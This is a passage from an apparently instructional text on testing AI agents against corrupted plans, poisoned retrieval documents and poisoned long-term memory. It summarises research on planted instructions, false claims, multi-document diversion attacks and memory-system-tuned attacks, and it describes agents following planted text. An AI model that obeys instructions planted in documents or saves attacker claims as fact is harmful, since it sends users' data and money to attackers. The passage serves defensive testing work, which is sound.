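This standard is reasonable for settled facts but risky for facts that change, because a model can't tell from the inside whether what it knows is still true. An assistant that holds on to its own knowledge would ignore a false invoice, but it would also ignore the email about the move to Quay Street. A tester should include one case where memory is right and the document is outdated, and another where the reverse is true, because an assistant that always trusts the same source will fail one of them.

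Zeng and colleagues applied these rules to nine models and 6,000 questions about company reports, economic surveys and housing policy. Scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.65 for damaged queries and from 0.36 to 0.51 for altered documents. In their abstract, they call documents the weakest point throughout, but two of the nine models scored even lower with the results of ordinary searches. The query and document scores are averages over damaged versions only, with no clean score for comparison, so they mix the effect of the damage with the difficulty of the questions. The marking is also loose, since an answer passes if it contains the gold answer as a string. If the gold answer were "5 Quay Street", "15 Quay Street" would count as correct.

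Prior knowledge is no guarantee of resistance, as RAGStress shows. Qwen3-32B knew more of the answers than Claude Opus 4.6 but gave in to false documents far more often. Its score fell from 83.1% unaided to 29.9%, so for at least half of all the questions, a document talked it out of an answer it had. Comparing a run without documents to a run with false ones separates these cases:

| Without documents | With false documents | Likely explanation |
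|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model kept its own answer, which says little about how it judges evidence |
| Right | Wrong | The document overrode what the model knew |
| Wrong or abstained | Abstained | The model may have distrusted the document |
| Wrong or abstained | Wrong | It followed the document or guessed |
| Wrong or abstained | Right | Luck, or a clue left in the document |

Using invented clients and addresses removes most of the risk that an agent will answer correctly without reading the documents, but its memory store can still supply the answer. If the store holds 5 Quay Street and an old invoice shows 12 Station Road, the agent may give the correct address without opening the invoice. To test how the agent judges documents, the tester should remove the address from a copy of the store. To test the whole agent, they can leave the address in and check the log to see what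 the agent read.

### Damage to the agent's own plan

An agent on a long job also depends on text that it wrote itself or inherited from an earlier session, such as a summary, a retrieved memory or a plan. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, damaged this carried-over context along with three other inputs. They removed something, added something irrelevant or made something incorrect, which gives twelve kinds of damage. For the office assistant, they might look like this:

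| Input | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Leaves out which contract | Adds a long account of last year's negotiations | Misspells the client's name |
| Written procedure | Omits the step of checking the address | Includes an obsolete procedure beside the current one | Puts posting before signing |
| Carried-over context | Drops the note about Friday closing | Adds notes about another client | Points to last year's address list |
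| Tool description | Hides the postcode field | Lists a courier tool that doesn't exist | Claims that the address book covers only suppliers |

Ten models did 25 professional tasks from the APEX-Agents benchmark and 25 software tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark, once clean and once with each kind of damage. Damage lowered the average score from 70.3 to 55.0 on the professional tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the software tasks. On the professional tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score, 88.0, but fell to 47.0 with damage, while the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3. Each clean score comes from a single run of 25 tasks, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the two DeepSeek models on damaged tasks is too large to be due to chance.

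One of the professional tasks asked how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. Companies often trade at a multiple of their annual earnings, so the calculation is:

Value added = (buyer's multiple − multiple paid) × target's earnings

The agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The buyer traded at 17.1 times earnings and paid 4.5 times earnings for a company earning $466 million, so the right answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million. The researchers deleted the buyer's multiple from the plan the agent had inherited, but the figure still appeared twice in a presentation the agent could open, and the request mentioned the buyer's multiples. The agent dismissed that part of the request as irrelevant, searched the presentation only for the earnings figure, and answered 4.5 × 466, or $2,097.0 million, which is the price of the company. The agent would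 have received the missing figure if it had asked.

In a legal task, the damaged plan directed the agent to an internal policy note instead of earlier filings. The agent read a draft memo, reasoned correctly about the rule and then deferred to the draft, which was wrong. The agent succeeded at both tasks when the plans were undamaged, so it was capable of the work, but with the damaged plan it searched only where the plan directed it.

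Xu and colleagues read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a damaged task after passing the clean one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and in 13, its first visible error was accepting a corrupted value and carrying it forward. The agent didn't suspect the input in any of the 30 runs. Because the audit covered only failures, it can't show how often agents notice damage and recover. The agent might also have failed some of these tasks on a second clean run. A tester repeating the exercise should also read an equal number of runs in which the agent succeeded on a damaged task.

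Damage that causes no error message may be the most dangerous. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered success by 21 points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about 5. The groups had only about 20 runs each, but the difference is plausible because a call to a missing tool fails at once, while a misdescribed tool keeps working. Damage also raised the average cost of that model's successful runs by 73%, although the median barely moved. A few runs had looped before finding the answer, which is a reason to record cost as well as outcome.

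The tester can save the plan the office assistant writes at the end of one session, delete the line about checking the client's address, and start the next session from the edited copy. AgentPerturb's instructions for generating damage forbid changing the value of a number, so a plan with a wrong number needs a separate test. The tester could change "5 Quay Street" to "15 Quay Street" in the plan and leave the correct address in the memory store, to see whether the assistant checks the plan against the store.

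## Testing agentic retrieval against poisoned documents

Damaged and outdated documents reach the office assistant by accident, but a supplier might plant an invoice with a false address to receive the client's contract. Testing for this first requires deciding who the attacker is.

### Writing down the threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can do, knows and wants. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without one, because the same assistant could score 5% against one attacker and 80% against another. For the office assistant, it might read:

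| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What the attacker can place | One invoice a month, which the assistant files in a searchable folder |
| What the attacker knows | The client's name, and that the assistant looks up an address before posting a contract, but not which model or search software it uses |
| What the attacker wants | The contract goes to an address the attacker controls |
| What share of the documents the attacker controls | One of the ten that a search for the client's address returns |

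*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attacks and sorts them by aim. Some make the system give a specific wrong answer to a specific question. Others make it refuse to answer a specific question, or any question that contains a certain name or phrase. A refusal attack on the office assistant might leave a rival's invoices unpaid. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) also covers attacks that extract private documents, which need a different test.

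Ten of the 13 attacks assume that the attacker knows the question in advance. Six assume access to the inner workings of the search model, but none assumes access to those of the answer model. Assuming the attacker knows the question is reasonable for an assistant that sends a contract to every new client, but less so for one that answers whatever the staff ask. To test against a less informed attacker, one person can prepare the planted documents and another can reword the tasks afterwards.

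The attacker's share of the documents can mean the share of the whole collection or the share of what the model reads. Research on these attacks largely starts from PoisonedRAG, which Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, describes as the first systematic attack of its kind. PoisonedRAG planted five passages for each question in a system that read five per question, and reported success rates above 90%. Planted text could therefore fill everything the model read, so the result shows that a model accepts false text when it has no other evidence, but not how it handles conflicting passages. In Korn's own experiment, the attacker planted one passage per question in a collection of 2.68 million. When the attacker had written the passage so that the search would find it, it was almost always among the ten returned. A tester should therefore report the attacker's share of what the model reads,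 since the share of the whole collection is not very informative.

### False claims and planted instructions

A poisoned document can contain a false claim, such as a new address for the client, or an instruction to the agent that reads it. An agent that believes the false claim is still doing its job, but with bad evidence. A rule against following instructions in documents might stop the agent from obeying the planted instruction, but not from believing the false claim, because genuine clients also announce their moves in documents. The tester should therefore test the two separately and report a rate for each.

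Whether planted instructions or false claims work better depends on the system. In plain RAG, Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that planted instructions succeeded on 94% of questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answered from Wikipedia, while PoisonedRAG's false claims succeeded on 62%. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple planted instruction on agents that search repeatedly. The instruction worked in 16% to 21% of runs on one agent design and in almost none on another, which used models trained to reason at length before answering.

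The attack's measured success rate also depends on how replies are marked. An assistant may mention the false address to reject it, and that shouldn't count as a successful attack. Korn counts an attack as successful only if the reply contains the attacker's answer and doesn't give the right one. Under this rule, the strongest attack on plain RAG succeeded on 83% of questions, but the attacker's answer appeared in about 92% of replies. If the assistant is given a task, the tester can avoid this problem by checking which address it entered in the courier's form.

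### Retrieval rate times compliance rate

To succeed, a poisoned document has to reach the model, and the model has to act on it:

Attack success rate = retrieval rate × compliance rate

The retrieval rate is the share of runs in which the search returns the planted document. The compliance rate is the share of those runs in which the agent then says or does what the attacker wanted.

In one of Korn's tests of plain RAG, the search found a false passage for about 61.5% of questions, and the model gave the attacker's false answer to 52.1% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives 32.0%, slightly below the measured attack success rate of 32.8%. The difference arises because the model also gave the attacker's answer to about 2% of the questions for which the search had missed the passage. Those answers matched by coincidence and weren't successful attacks. A run without any planted text would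 show how often such matches occur.

Two assistants with the same attack success rate can need different repairs. Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks on each:

| | Planted invoice retrieved | False address used | Retrieval rate | Compliance rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60 | 15 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Assistant B | 20 | 15 | 20% | 75% | 15% |

An attacker who learns to write invoices that Assistant B's search finds could raise its rate from 15% to about 75%, while the same improvement would raise Assistant A's only to about 25%. Assistant B's compliance rate comes from just 20 runs, though, so its 95% interval is about 53% to 89%. A more precise estimate requires more runs in which the agent reads the planted text.

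### Placing text directly in the workflow

A tester can skip the search and insert hostile text directly at a chosen point in the agent's workflow, such as in a search result. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* describes a method of this kind, developed by a team from the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI. The tester places probes at later points in the workflow to see what happens to the text. Each test specifies the attacker's objective, where the text is inserted, where measurements are taken and how the result is scored.

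The team tried this on a research assistant that searches for material, summarises it and refines the summary into a report. They ran 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each, repeated everything five times and measured the results at three points, for a total of 6,930 measurements. Some attacks weakened as the text passed through the later stages, and others persisted. A tester who looked only at the finished report would miss the attacks that weakened, although a small change to the workflow might let them through.

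Direct placement measures how often the agent obeys a poisoned document, but not how often it retrieves one. If the office assistant obeys 40% of the invoices that a tester puts straight into its search results, the real attack success rate could be anything from 0% to 40%. The method also doesn't show whether the assistant would have run that search at all, whether the planted line would have survived when the invoice was split into chunks, or which genuine documents would have appeared beside it. The tester can measure these by putting the same invoices in the folder and running the whole system, so the two tests together give both the retrieval rate and the compliance rate.

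The team also put some probes outside documents. In its paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), the closer study of defences places the attack in the user's message, so that study is not evidence about poisoned documents.

The attack scores also call for caution, because the judge that assigned them agreed with human labels on only 76.8% of a sample. If it mislabeled successful and failed attacks at the same rate, a true attack success rate of 5% would appear as about 26%. Checking the address in the courier's form would also avoid much of this error.

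### One planted passage, four designs

Korn ran the whole system, including search, to test whether a design that can compare sources resists poisoning better than plain RAG. The experiment tested four designs, all using GPT-5-mini, on 921 factual questions for which an ordinary search had found correct evidence in its first ten results.

For each question, Korn prepared two passages that gave the same wrong answer and tested them separately. One was a plain false statement in the style of an encyclopedia, representing ordinary errors in a collection. The other was an attack called CorruptRAG-AK, designed to turn up in the search and make the reader distrust the sources that contradict it.

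| Design | How it works | Right answers without an attack | Success of plain false passage | Success of deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RAG | Searches once and answers from ten passages | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic RAG | The model chooses its searches and when to stop | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| MADAM-RAG | Ten copies of the model read one passage each, then debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
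| Recursive language model (RLM) | The model writes code to work through about 2,600 passages | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The last two columns count only questions that the design answered correctly without an attack and for which it received the planted passage. Vanilla RAG, agentic RAG and the RLM were about equally accurate on clean documents, so a tester who measured only that accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one.

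Agentic RAG did well against the plain false passage, and Korn recommends it where ordinary errors are the main worry. But Korn planted only one false passage per question, and real outdated documents often agree with each other. The deliberate attack still fooled the agent on nearly half the questions. The agent also seems to have rarely warned the user that its sources conflicted. The judge marked 14.9% of replies as containing such a warning, but a check against human labels suggests the true figure was only 7% or 8%.

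The RLM resisted the deliberate attack best, but its median response time was 79.5 seconds, compared with 11.0 for agentic RAG and 6.4 for vanilla RAG. Korn can't tell whether the RLM did better because it compared passages more carefully or because it read so many genuine ones. Reading widely also meant that it encountered the plain false passage more often, on about 94.5% of questions compared with 61.5% for the other designs. As a result, that passage fooled the RLM on 18.7% of all questions, compared with 11.4% for agentic RAG.

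Korn's version of MADAM-RAG failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack, so its results are weak evidence about whether debate works as a defence. The original system performed much better, and Korn's version differed from it in several ways.

#### How much of the attack was persuasion

The deliberate attack succeeded against agentic RAG on 45.9% of all questions and the plain passage on 11.4%, a gap of 34.5 points. To separate the effect of the attack's wording from that of its being easier to find, Korn compared the passages on questions for which the search found both. The deliberate attack still led by 30.2 points, so Korn attributes 88% of the gap (30.2 ÷ 34.5) to persuasive content.

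Persuasion accounts for 88% of the attack's lead over a plain false passage, not of all its successes. This share depends on the order of the calculation, because retrieval and compliance multiply. If the attacker had made the plain passage more persuasive but no easier to find, it would have gained 30.2 points only on the 61.5% of questions where it was retrieved. That is about 18.6 points overall, or 54% of the gap. Persuasion's share therefore ranges from 54% to 88%, depending on the order.

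Korn also suggests that repeated searching amplifies the attacker's language, because 63% of agentic RAG's wrong answers repeated some of the attacker's typical wording, compared with 34% for vanilla RAG. A simpler explanation is that the agent describes its search in its replies, so it has more chances to repeat what it read.

The experiment used one fairly small model and public questions whose answers the model may have learned in training. The attacker used the same passage against every design, so an attacker who adapted it to the RLM could probably do better than 24.4%.

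### Attacks that continue over several searches

Korn's attacker planted a single passage and relied on the agent believing it. The attacker in *KidnapRAG* instead plants a series of documents that lead the agent away from the user's question, one search at a time, until it reaches the attacker's answer. This attacker can publish documents but can't access the model or the search software. In the main test, the attacker could see the searches that the agent displayed to its users and planted five documents for each search.

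Choi and colleagues tested two agent designs, with two models each, on three sets of questions that require several facts. These are the results for HotpotQA:

| Model | Right answers, no attack | Right answers under attack | KidnapRAG success | Best of five other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 20% | 39% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| QwQ-32B | 71% | 35% | 51% | 4% |
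| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 68% | 46% | 23% | 9% |

Over all three sets, KidnapRAG succeeded in 23% to 78% of runs.

In one example, the user asked whether two plants were both orchids. When the agent encountered a single hostile document, it noted the conflicting information, searched for the second plant and resumed the original task. When it encountered the series of hostile documents, it began pursuing a search objective unrelated to orchids and never returned to the question.

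The same content was much less effective in a single document. Its success rate fell from 39% to 12% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 51% to 6% for QwQ-32B. A tester who plants documents one at a time would therefore greatly overestimate how safe these agents are.

Success with QwQ-32B rose from 19% with a series of two documents to 51% with five, then fell to 31% with six. If the steps were independent, success would fall as the series grew, because the agent would have more chances to leave it. With an 80% chance of success at each step, two steps would succeed 64% of the time and five steps 33%. Each diversion seems to have made the agent more likely to accept the next one. The headline rates use the best length for each combination of model and question set, which is fair for an attacker who can try several lengths but overstates the success of one who has a single chance.

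When the researchers left out the final document, which supplies the attacker's answer, the attack success rate was zero by definition. But Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 68% to 24%. That drop could be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working.

These rates aren't comparable with Korn's. The attacker here wanted the agent to give a harmful response, which the paper withholds, and a model may be less likely to give one than to repeat a wrong fact. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may be harder to divert. Hiding the agent's searches from the attacker lowered the attack's success rate from 51% to 38% with QwQ-32B but left it at 23% with DeepSeek-R1-32B.

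A tester can look for this kind of failure by reading the agent's search queries in order. If someone asks for the client's address and the fourth search is about a company that isn't in the request, a document has probably diverted the agent from its task, whatever the final answer is.

### How much correct evidence is enough

Searching again can protect an agent only if it finds correct evidence and the agent gives that evidence enough weight. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli et al., 2025) tested the second condition on 49 health questions, such as whether a treatment works. The models received the documents directly, so the experiment measured whether they followed the documents, not whether they could find them.

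The researchers took real web pages that experts had already labelled as helpful or harmful, and added false documents. Two of the researchers had helped generate these documents for an earlier study, using six methods. The most damaging were those that a model wrote from scratch to support the wrong answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 reached the right conclusion on general health questions when it read documents of this kind and the user's wording leaned towards the correct answer.

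| What GPT-4.1 read | Right conclusions |
|---|---|
| No documents | 92.5% |
| One helpful document | 97.4% |
| One false document | 1.7% |
| One false and one helpful document | 39.1% to 45.0%, depending on the order |
| Eight false and two helpful passages | 4.35% |
| Eight helpful and two false passages | 100% |

The table supports a weaker claim than the abstract's conclusion that models can stay robust when helpful evidence is also present. Models stayed robust only when most of the evidence was helpful. One helpful document raised GPT-4.1's accuracy, but only to below half, well short of its score with no documents at all. Two helpful passages among ten had almost no effect. The results for ten passages rest on very few questions, about 23 judging by the percentages, so 4.35% would be a single right answer.

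The models resisted false documents better on questions about COVID-19 than on general health questions. With neutral wording and the most damaging documents, GPT-4.1 answered 19.2% of the COVID-19 questions correctly, compared with 4.4% of the general health questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models harder against misinformation about the pandemic. If so, testing an agent on a famous topic will make it look safer than it is on an obscure one, such as a small client's address.

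The user's wording also affected accuracy. Without any documents, GPT-4.1 was right 92.5% of the time when the question leaned towards the truth and 66.7% when it leaned away from it. Testers should therefore keep the wording the same when comparing runs with and without planted text.

In another test, software ranked all the passages and gave the model the top ten, about 94% of which were false. Amirshahi and colleagues attribute this to the false documents' design, which helps them rank highly. But each question came with six false documents for every helpful one, so about 77% of the general health documents were false before any ranking. The model's score of 17.3% therefore applies to a case where an attacker has already written most of the collection.

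### When another search makes an agent safer

Each further search can find evidence against a planted document, but it can also find the planted document itself. More searching therefore lowers the attack success rate only if the compliance rate falls by a larger factor than the chance of finding the planted document rises. Suppose a search has a 30% chance of returning the false invoice, and the assistant believes the invoice half the time if it doesn't look any further. The attack success rate is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. With four independent searches, the chance that at least one returns the invoice rises to 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%. If the genuine documents the assistant also finds cut the compliance rate from 50% to 20%, the attack success rate is 0.76 × 0.2, which is still about 15%.

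In Korn's experiment, agentic RAG was less likely than vanilla RAG to accept a planted passage it had read, and its later searches seem to have done little harm. When its first search missed the plain false passage, it gave the attacker's answer about 2% of the time, the same as vanilla RAG, which searched only once. But Korn had kept only questions with correct evidence near the top of the results, so the agent never needed much searching to find it.

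Zhang, Xin and colleagues varied the amount of correct evidence by adding more texts with the right answer to the collection. The systems in this comparison were plain RAG:

| Attack on Natural Questions | Original collection | More correct texts | Many more correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the search model | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |

Both attacks became less effective, but perhaps for different reasons. For CorruptRAG-AK, the researchers' score for how well the search retrieved planted texts fell from 0.95 to 0.40 and then 0.17, roughly in step with the attack's success. The correct texts seem mainly to have pushed the planted ones out of the results. PoisonedRAG's success fell much faster than its retrieval score, so the model was probably also rejecting planted passages that it read. An office with only one genuine email about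 a client's move has neither form of protection.

Tran and colleagues consider it an open question whether newer designs such as agentic RAG reduce attacks or merely change them. On this evidence, repeated search helps when correct documents are plentiful and the agent keeps to the user's question. It hurts when the attacker wrote most of the documents the search can find, or when a planted document determines what the agent searches for next.

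A tester can find out which applies by running the same task on three versions of the office folder:

- One planted invoice and several genuine documents that show 5 Quay Street.
- One planted invoice and no other document that gives the client's address.
- One genuine document and several planted ones that agree with each other and prompt further searches.

The tester should run each version with a limit of one search and again with the assistant's normal limit, recording which searches returned planted text, which returned the right address, and what the assistant did in the end. If the extra searches lower the attack success rate only in the first version, the assistant depends on the office having good records. In the second version, the right response is to ask the client, unless the assistant has the address in memory, so the tester should run this version with and without the address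 in the memory store. Every run should start from a fresh copy of the store, in case the assistant saved the false address during an earlier run.

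## Testing whether poisoned content persists in memory

Starting every run from a fresh copy of the memory store keeps one test from affecting the next, but in ordinary use nobody resets the store. Suppose a supplier's invoice in June falsely says that the client has moved to a new address. The assistant pays the invoice correctly and sends nothing to the false address, so a test of that session finds no harm, but the assistant saves the address to memory. In August, a colleague asks it to send the client a contract, and it uses the saved address and sends the contract to the attacker. By then the invoice has been out of its context window for weeks, and the attacker has done nothing since June.

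If an assistant has memory, an attacker needs it to read the text only once. The assistant may reword the text when saving it, turning a supplier's claim into a statement of fact with no source. Weeks can pass before a task requires that memory. If the assistant then posts a contract to the false address and saves a note that it did so, the note becomes a second memory that seems to confirm the first. The abstract of *Hidden in Memory*, a study of "sleeper" attacks, describes false memories about a user that lie dormant and then re-emerge in several later conversations.

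### How outside text gets into the store

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways an agent writes to its long-term memory. The examples use the false invoice.

| Route | What prompts the write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The invoice asks the assistant to save the new address |
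| Standing policy | A general rule to save useful information | The assistant decides that a change of address is worth keeping |
| Condensing a session | The context window fills up or the session ends | The summary of the day's invoices mentions the move |
| Learning a procedure | The agent finishes a job that it may have to repeat | The assistant's notes on paying this supplier include a step that updates the client's address |

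Only the first route requires the document to contain an instruction. A tester who plants only instructions will miss much of the risk, because an assistant can refuse every instruction on an invoice and still save a false claim that looks like ordinary business news.

### One planted text, followed through later tasks

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 155 task sequences to measure what happens after the agent reads the planted text. The tasks come from AgentDojo, an older security benchmark, and cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In 93 sequences, all the tasks come from one area. Another 31 mix all four areas, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after an average of 48 sessions of harmless conversation.

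Each task is a separate session. Before each session, the memory system searches for records related to the request and adds them to the prompt. Afterward, it saves the session using its own method. In one session, usually the first, the researchers add text to a single tool result, such as the contents of an email, and don't intervene again. Depending on the area, the attacker wants the agent to email a certain person, transfer $10, recommend a particular hotel or send a Slack message.

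The researchers tested five memory systems: A-MEM, Mem0, Graphiti (the graph software behind Zep), Letta (which grew out of MemGPT) and Memora (not the benchmark of the same name). In the main experiments, the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the tasks, managed the memories and judged the results.

Because memory is searched automatically before each task, the results are only limited evidence about agentic retrieval, where the agent decides when to search. Such an agent might never look up the planted record, or might find it partway through an unrelated task.

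### The measures in order

Suppose a tester runs the office assistant through ten sequences. Each has one session with a false invoice and then nine more tasks, which makes 90 later tasks in all. These results are invented:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Share of sequences in which the store contains the planted text after the session that read it | 8 of 10 (80%) |
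| Retrieval | Share of later tasks for which the search returns planted text | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| Persistence only | Share of those retrievals that contain only the original record | 24 of 36 (67%) |
| Propagation only | Share that contain only later copies | 3 of 36 (8%) |
| Both | Share that contain the original and a copy | 9 of 36 (25%) |
| Reach per task | Share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted | 9 of 90 (10%) |
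| Reach per sequence | Share of sequences in which it does so at least once | 3 of 10 (30%) |

An LLM judge decides whether a record contains the planted text. It counts fragments as well as exact and reworded copies, so a retrieved record may not contain the whole false claim. The two reach measures exclude the session in which the agent first read the text, because the agent's behavior in that session could be a direct response to the document rather than to its memory.

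Persistence and propagation cover only records that a search returned. A false address in the store that no search finds counts only towards insertion, although a differently worded request could still retrieve it. A tester should therefore also search the store directly at the end of each sequence.

Reach per task depends on how many later tasks could use the planted text. If only two of the nine later tasks involve posting something to the client, the false address can reach at most 22% of the nine. In MemoryDojo's mixed sequences with A-MEM, planted text reached 22.3% of later tasks in the attacker's chosen area, but only 3.5% of tasks in other areas. It makes sense to report the tasks that need the client's address separately from the rest.

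### A-MEM and Mem0 compared

The table shows results, as percentages, for two systems across the 93 single-area sequences. Yang and colleagues first used plain attack texts, then texts tuned to each memory system.

| Measure | A-MEM, plain | Mem0, plain | A-MEM, tuned | Mem0, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys in the session that reads the text | 25.3 | 21.0 | 19.4 | 9.7 |
| Insertion | 98.9 | 60.8 | 97.8 | 77.4 |
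| Retrieval | 89.8 | 56.7 | 93.4 | 71.7 |
| Persistence only | 60.3 | 78.1 | 37.2 | 53.9 |
| Propagation only | 8.0 | 0.9 | 13.3 | 4.3 |
| Both | 31.7 | 21.0 | 49.5 | 41.7 |
| Reach per task | 21.0 | 7.9 | 44.0 | 21.0 |
| Reach per sequence | 45.7 | 14.5 | 71.0 | 39.8 |

With plain texts, the agent obeys at similar rates in the first session, 25.3% of the time with A-MEM and 21.0% with Mem0, but the two systems then diverge. A-MEM saves each session as a note that can keep much of the original text, so the planted text nearly always survives. Mem0 extracts separate facts, and in about 39% of runs the planted text wasn't among them.

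A-MEM also returned planted text for nine in ten later tasks, probably in part because the sequences were short. It adds one note per session and returns up to five. Judging by the sequence lengths, its store held five notes or fewer in about 58% of later tasks, so in those tasks the search was almost certain to return the planted note.

The agent obeyed the planted text in 23% of the tasks where A-MEM returned it and 14% of the tasks where Mem0 returned it. The agent therefore obeyed the text less often overall with Mem0, partly because Mem0 returned it in fewer tasks and partly because the agent was less likely to obey it when it was returned. Mem0 may have reworded the text into something less persuasive, but these figures aren't enough to confirm that.

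Copies of the planted text appeared in about 40% of A-MEM's poisoned retrievals and 22% of Mem0's. MemoryDojo probably understates copying because it leaves retrieved memories out of the record that the system saves after each task, so planted text can spread only if the agent repeats it or acts on it. An assistant that saves its whole context, including old memories, would copy planted text even in sessions where it ignored the text.

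The two reach measures can rank systems in opposite orders. Plain texts affected at least one task in 24.7% of sequences with Graphiti and 16.7% with Letta, but they reached 7.8% of all later tasks with Graphiti and 15.3% with Letta. In the sequences they affected, they reached an average of fewer than three tasks with Graphiti and about seven with Letta. Reach per sequence matters more for a confidential contract, because one wrong envelope may be enough to lose it. If an attack diverts a small payment each time, reach per task is the better guide to the total loss.

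### Attacks tuned to a memory system

A model tuned the attack texts on separate practice tasks, using a description of each memory system and reports of what had happened to earlier versions of the texts. Tuning increased reach per task in all five systems, by as little as 1.6 points in Graphiti and as much as 31.0 points in Letta.

The gains came at different stages. Mem0 saved more of the tuned texts. A-MEM had already been saving and returning nearly all the plain ones, so almost all of its increase came from the agent obeying retrieved texts more often, now 47% of the time. Later copies became more common in all five systems. The persistence-only figure for A-MEM fell from 60.3% to 37.2%, but the original record was still present in 87% of the poisoned retrievals, now often alongside a copy.

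With A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, tuning also made the agent less likely to obey at once, so the attacks were harder to notice at first. With Letta and Memora, immediate success rose by less than two points. With Mem0, the agent obeyed plain texts 21.0% of the time in the session where it read them and tuned texts 9.7% of the time, but tuning raised reach per task from 7.9% to 21.0%. A tester who watched only that first session would conclude that the tuned attack was weaker. In all five systems, immediate success was higher than reach per task with plain texts and lower with tuned texts.

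The texts were tuned on GPT-5.6 Luna but also worked, unevenly, on three other models. GPT-5.4 mini with Mem0 immediately followed the text in 64.5% of sequences, but the text reached only 2.0% of later tasks. When the same model used Memora, the text reached 48.7% of later tasks, compared with 29.8% for Luna. The model and memory system therefore need testing together, and again whenever either is replaced.

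### A store with a history

An assistant that has been in use for a year has far more in its memory store than a new one. To test how much this matters, Yang and colleagues loaded the store with the harmless conversations, 48 sessions on average, before running the mixed sequences. The table gives percentages with and without this preloading.

| System | Tasks reached, no history | Tasks reached, with history | Sequences reached, no history | Sequences reached, with history |
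|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2 | 4.7 | 46.8 | 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 2.7 | 1.5 | 25.0 | 12.9 |
| Letta | 14.3 | 0.0 | 37.9 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 32.3 | 21.8 |
| Memora | 8.4 | 5.3 | 60.5 | 45.2 |

Planted text affected a smaller share of later tasks in every system, but the results for whole sequences are less reassuring. With Memora, planted text affected only about one later task in nineteen, but it affected at least one task in 45.2% of sequences, because the small risk on each task adds up over as many as 60 tasks.

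Most of the fall came from the search, where the history of harmless sessions crowded out the planted text. A-MEM returned planted text for 70.0% of later tasks without the history and 38.0% with it, and Memora's rate fell from 74.4% to 44.2%. When either system returned the text, the agent obeyed it about as often with the history as without it, roughly 12% of the time.

Letta's results changed the most when the history was included. Letta puts a section of core memory into every prompt. Without the history, planted text still reached about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, while reach in the other systems declined as more sessions passed. With the history, Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9% and reach fell to zero. The researchers suggest that existing memories affect what Letta promotes to its core memory. If so, its safety depends on whether a particular text gets promoted,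 and an attacker who can try several texts needs only one to be promoted.

### When low reach means poor recall

An assistant with no memory would have a reach of zero, so attack figures should be reported with accuracy, just as attack success should be reported with utility. At the end of each sequence with a history, the researchers asked a question about the earlier harmless conversations. The table gives percentages for the same runs.

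| System | Planted text retrieved | Obeyed when retrieved | Tasks reached | Memory questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memora | 44.2 | 12.0 | 5.3 | 75.0 |
| A-MEM | 38.0 | 12.3 | 4.7 | 76.9 |
| Mem0 | 19.4 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 64.4 |
| Graphiti | 5.3 | 29.0 | 1.5 | 70.2 |
| Letta | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.2 |

Attacks succeeded most often against Memora and A-MEM, which also answered the most questions correctly. They succeeded about half as often against Mem0 because it returned the planted text less often. When Mem0 did return that text, the agent obeyed it slightly more often than with Memora or A-MEM. Mem0 also answered fewer legitimate questions correctly, so someone who chose it over A-MEM for its lower attack success rate might simply be getting an assistant that forgets more.

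Graphiti fits this explanation less well. It rarely returned planted text, yet it answered 70.2% of the questions. Its searches return short facts about how things are related, and in one banking run that the researchers inspected, the store held the whole planted text but the returned facts omitted it. This could be a real advantage, since Graphiti retrieved other information well enough. But the agent obeyed 29% of the planted text that Graphiti did return, the highest rate of the five, so an attacker who learned to write claims that Graphiti returns as short facts might do much better.

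The accuracy scores are too imprecise to rank the systems reliably. Each score is based on 31 questions, one per history, so its margin of error is about 15 points either way. The attacks may also have lowered the scores, because A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 were less accurate with poisoning than without it.

A tester can make a sharper comparison by planting a true fact in the same place as the false one. For example, one copy of the June invoice gives the false client address, and another gives the supplier's own new telephone number, which the assistant ought to keep. The same number of sessions later, the tester gives one copy of the assistant a contract to post and asks the other to ring the supplier. These results are invented:

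| | Uses the true telephone number | Uses the false address | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
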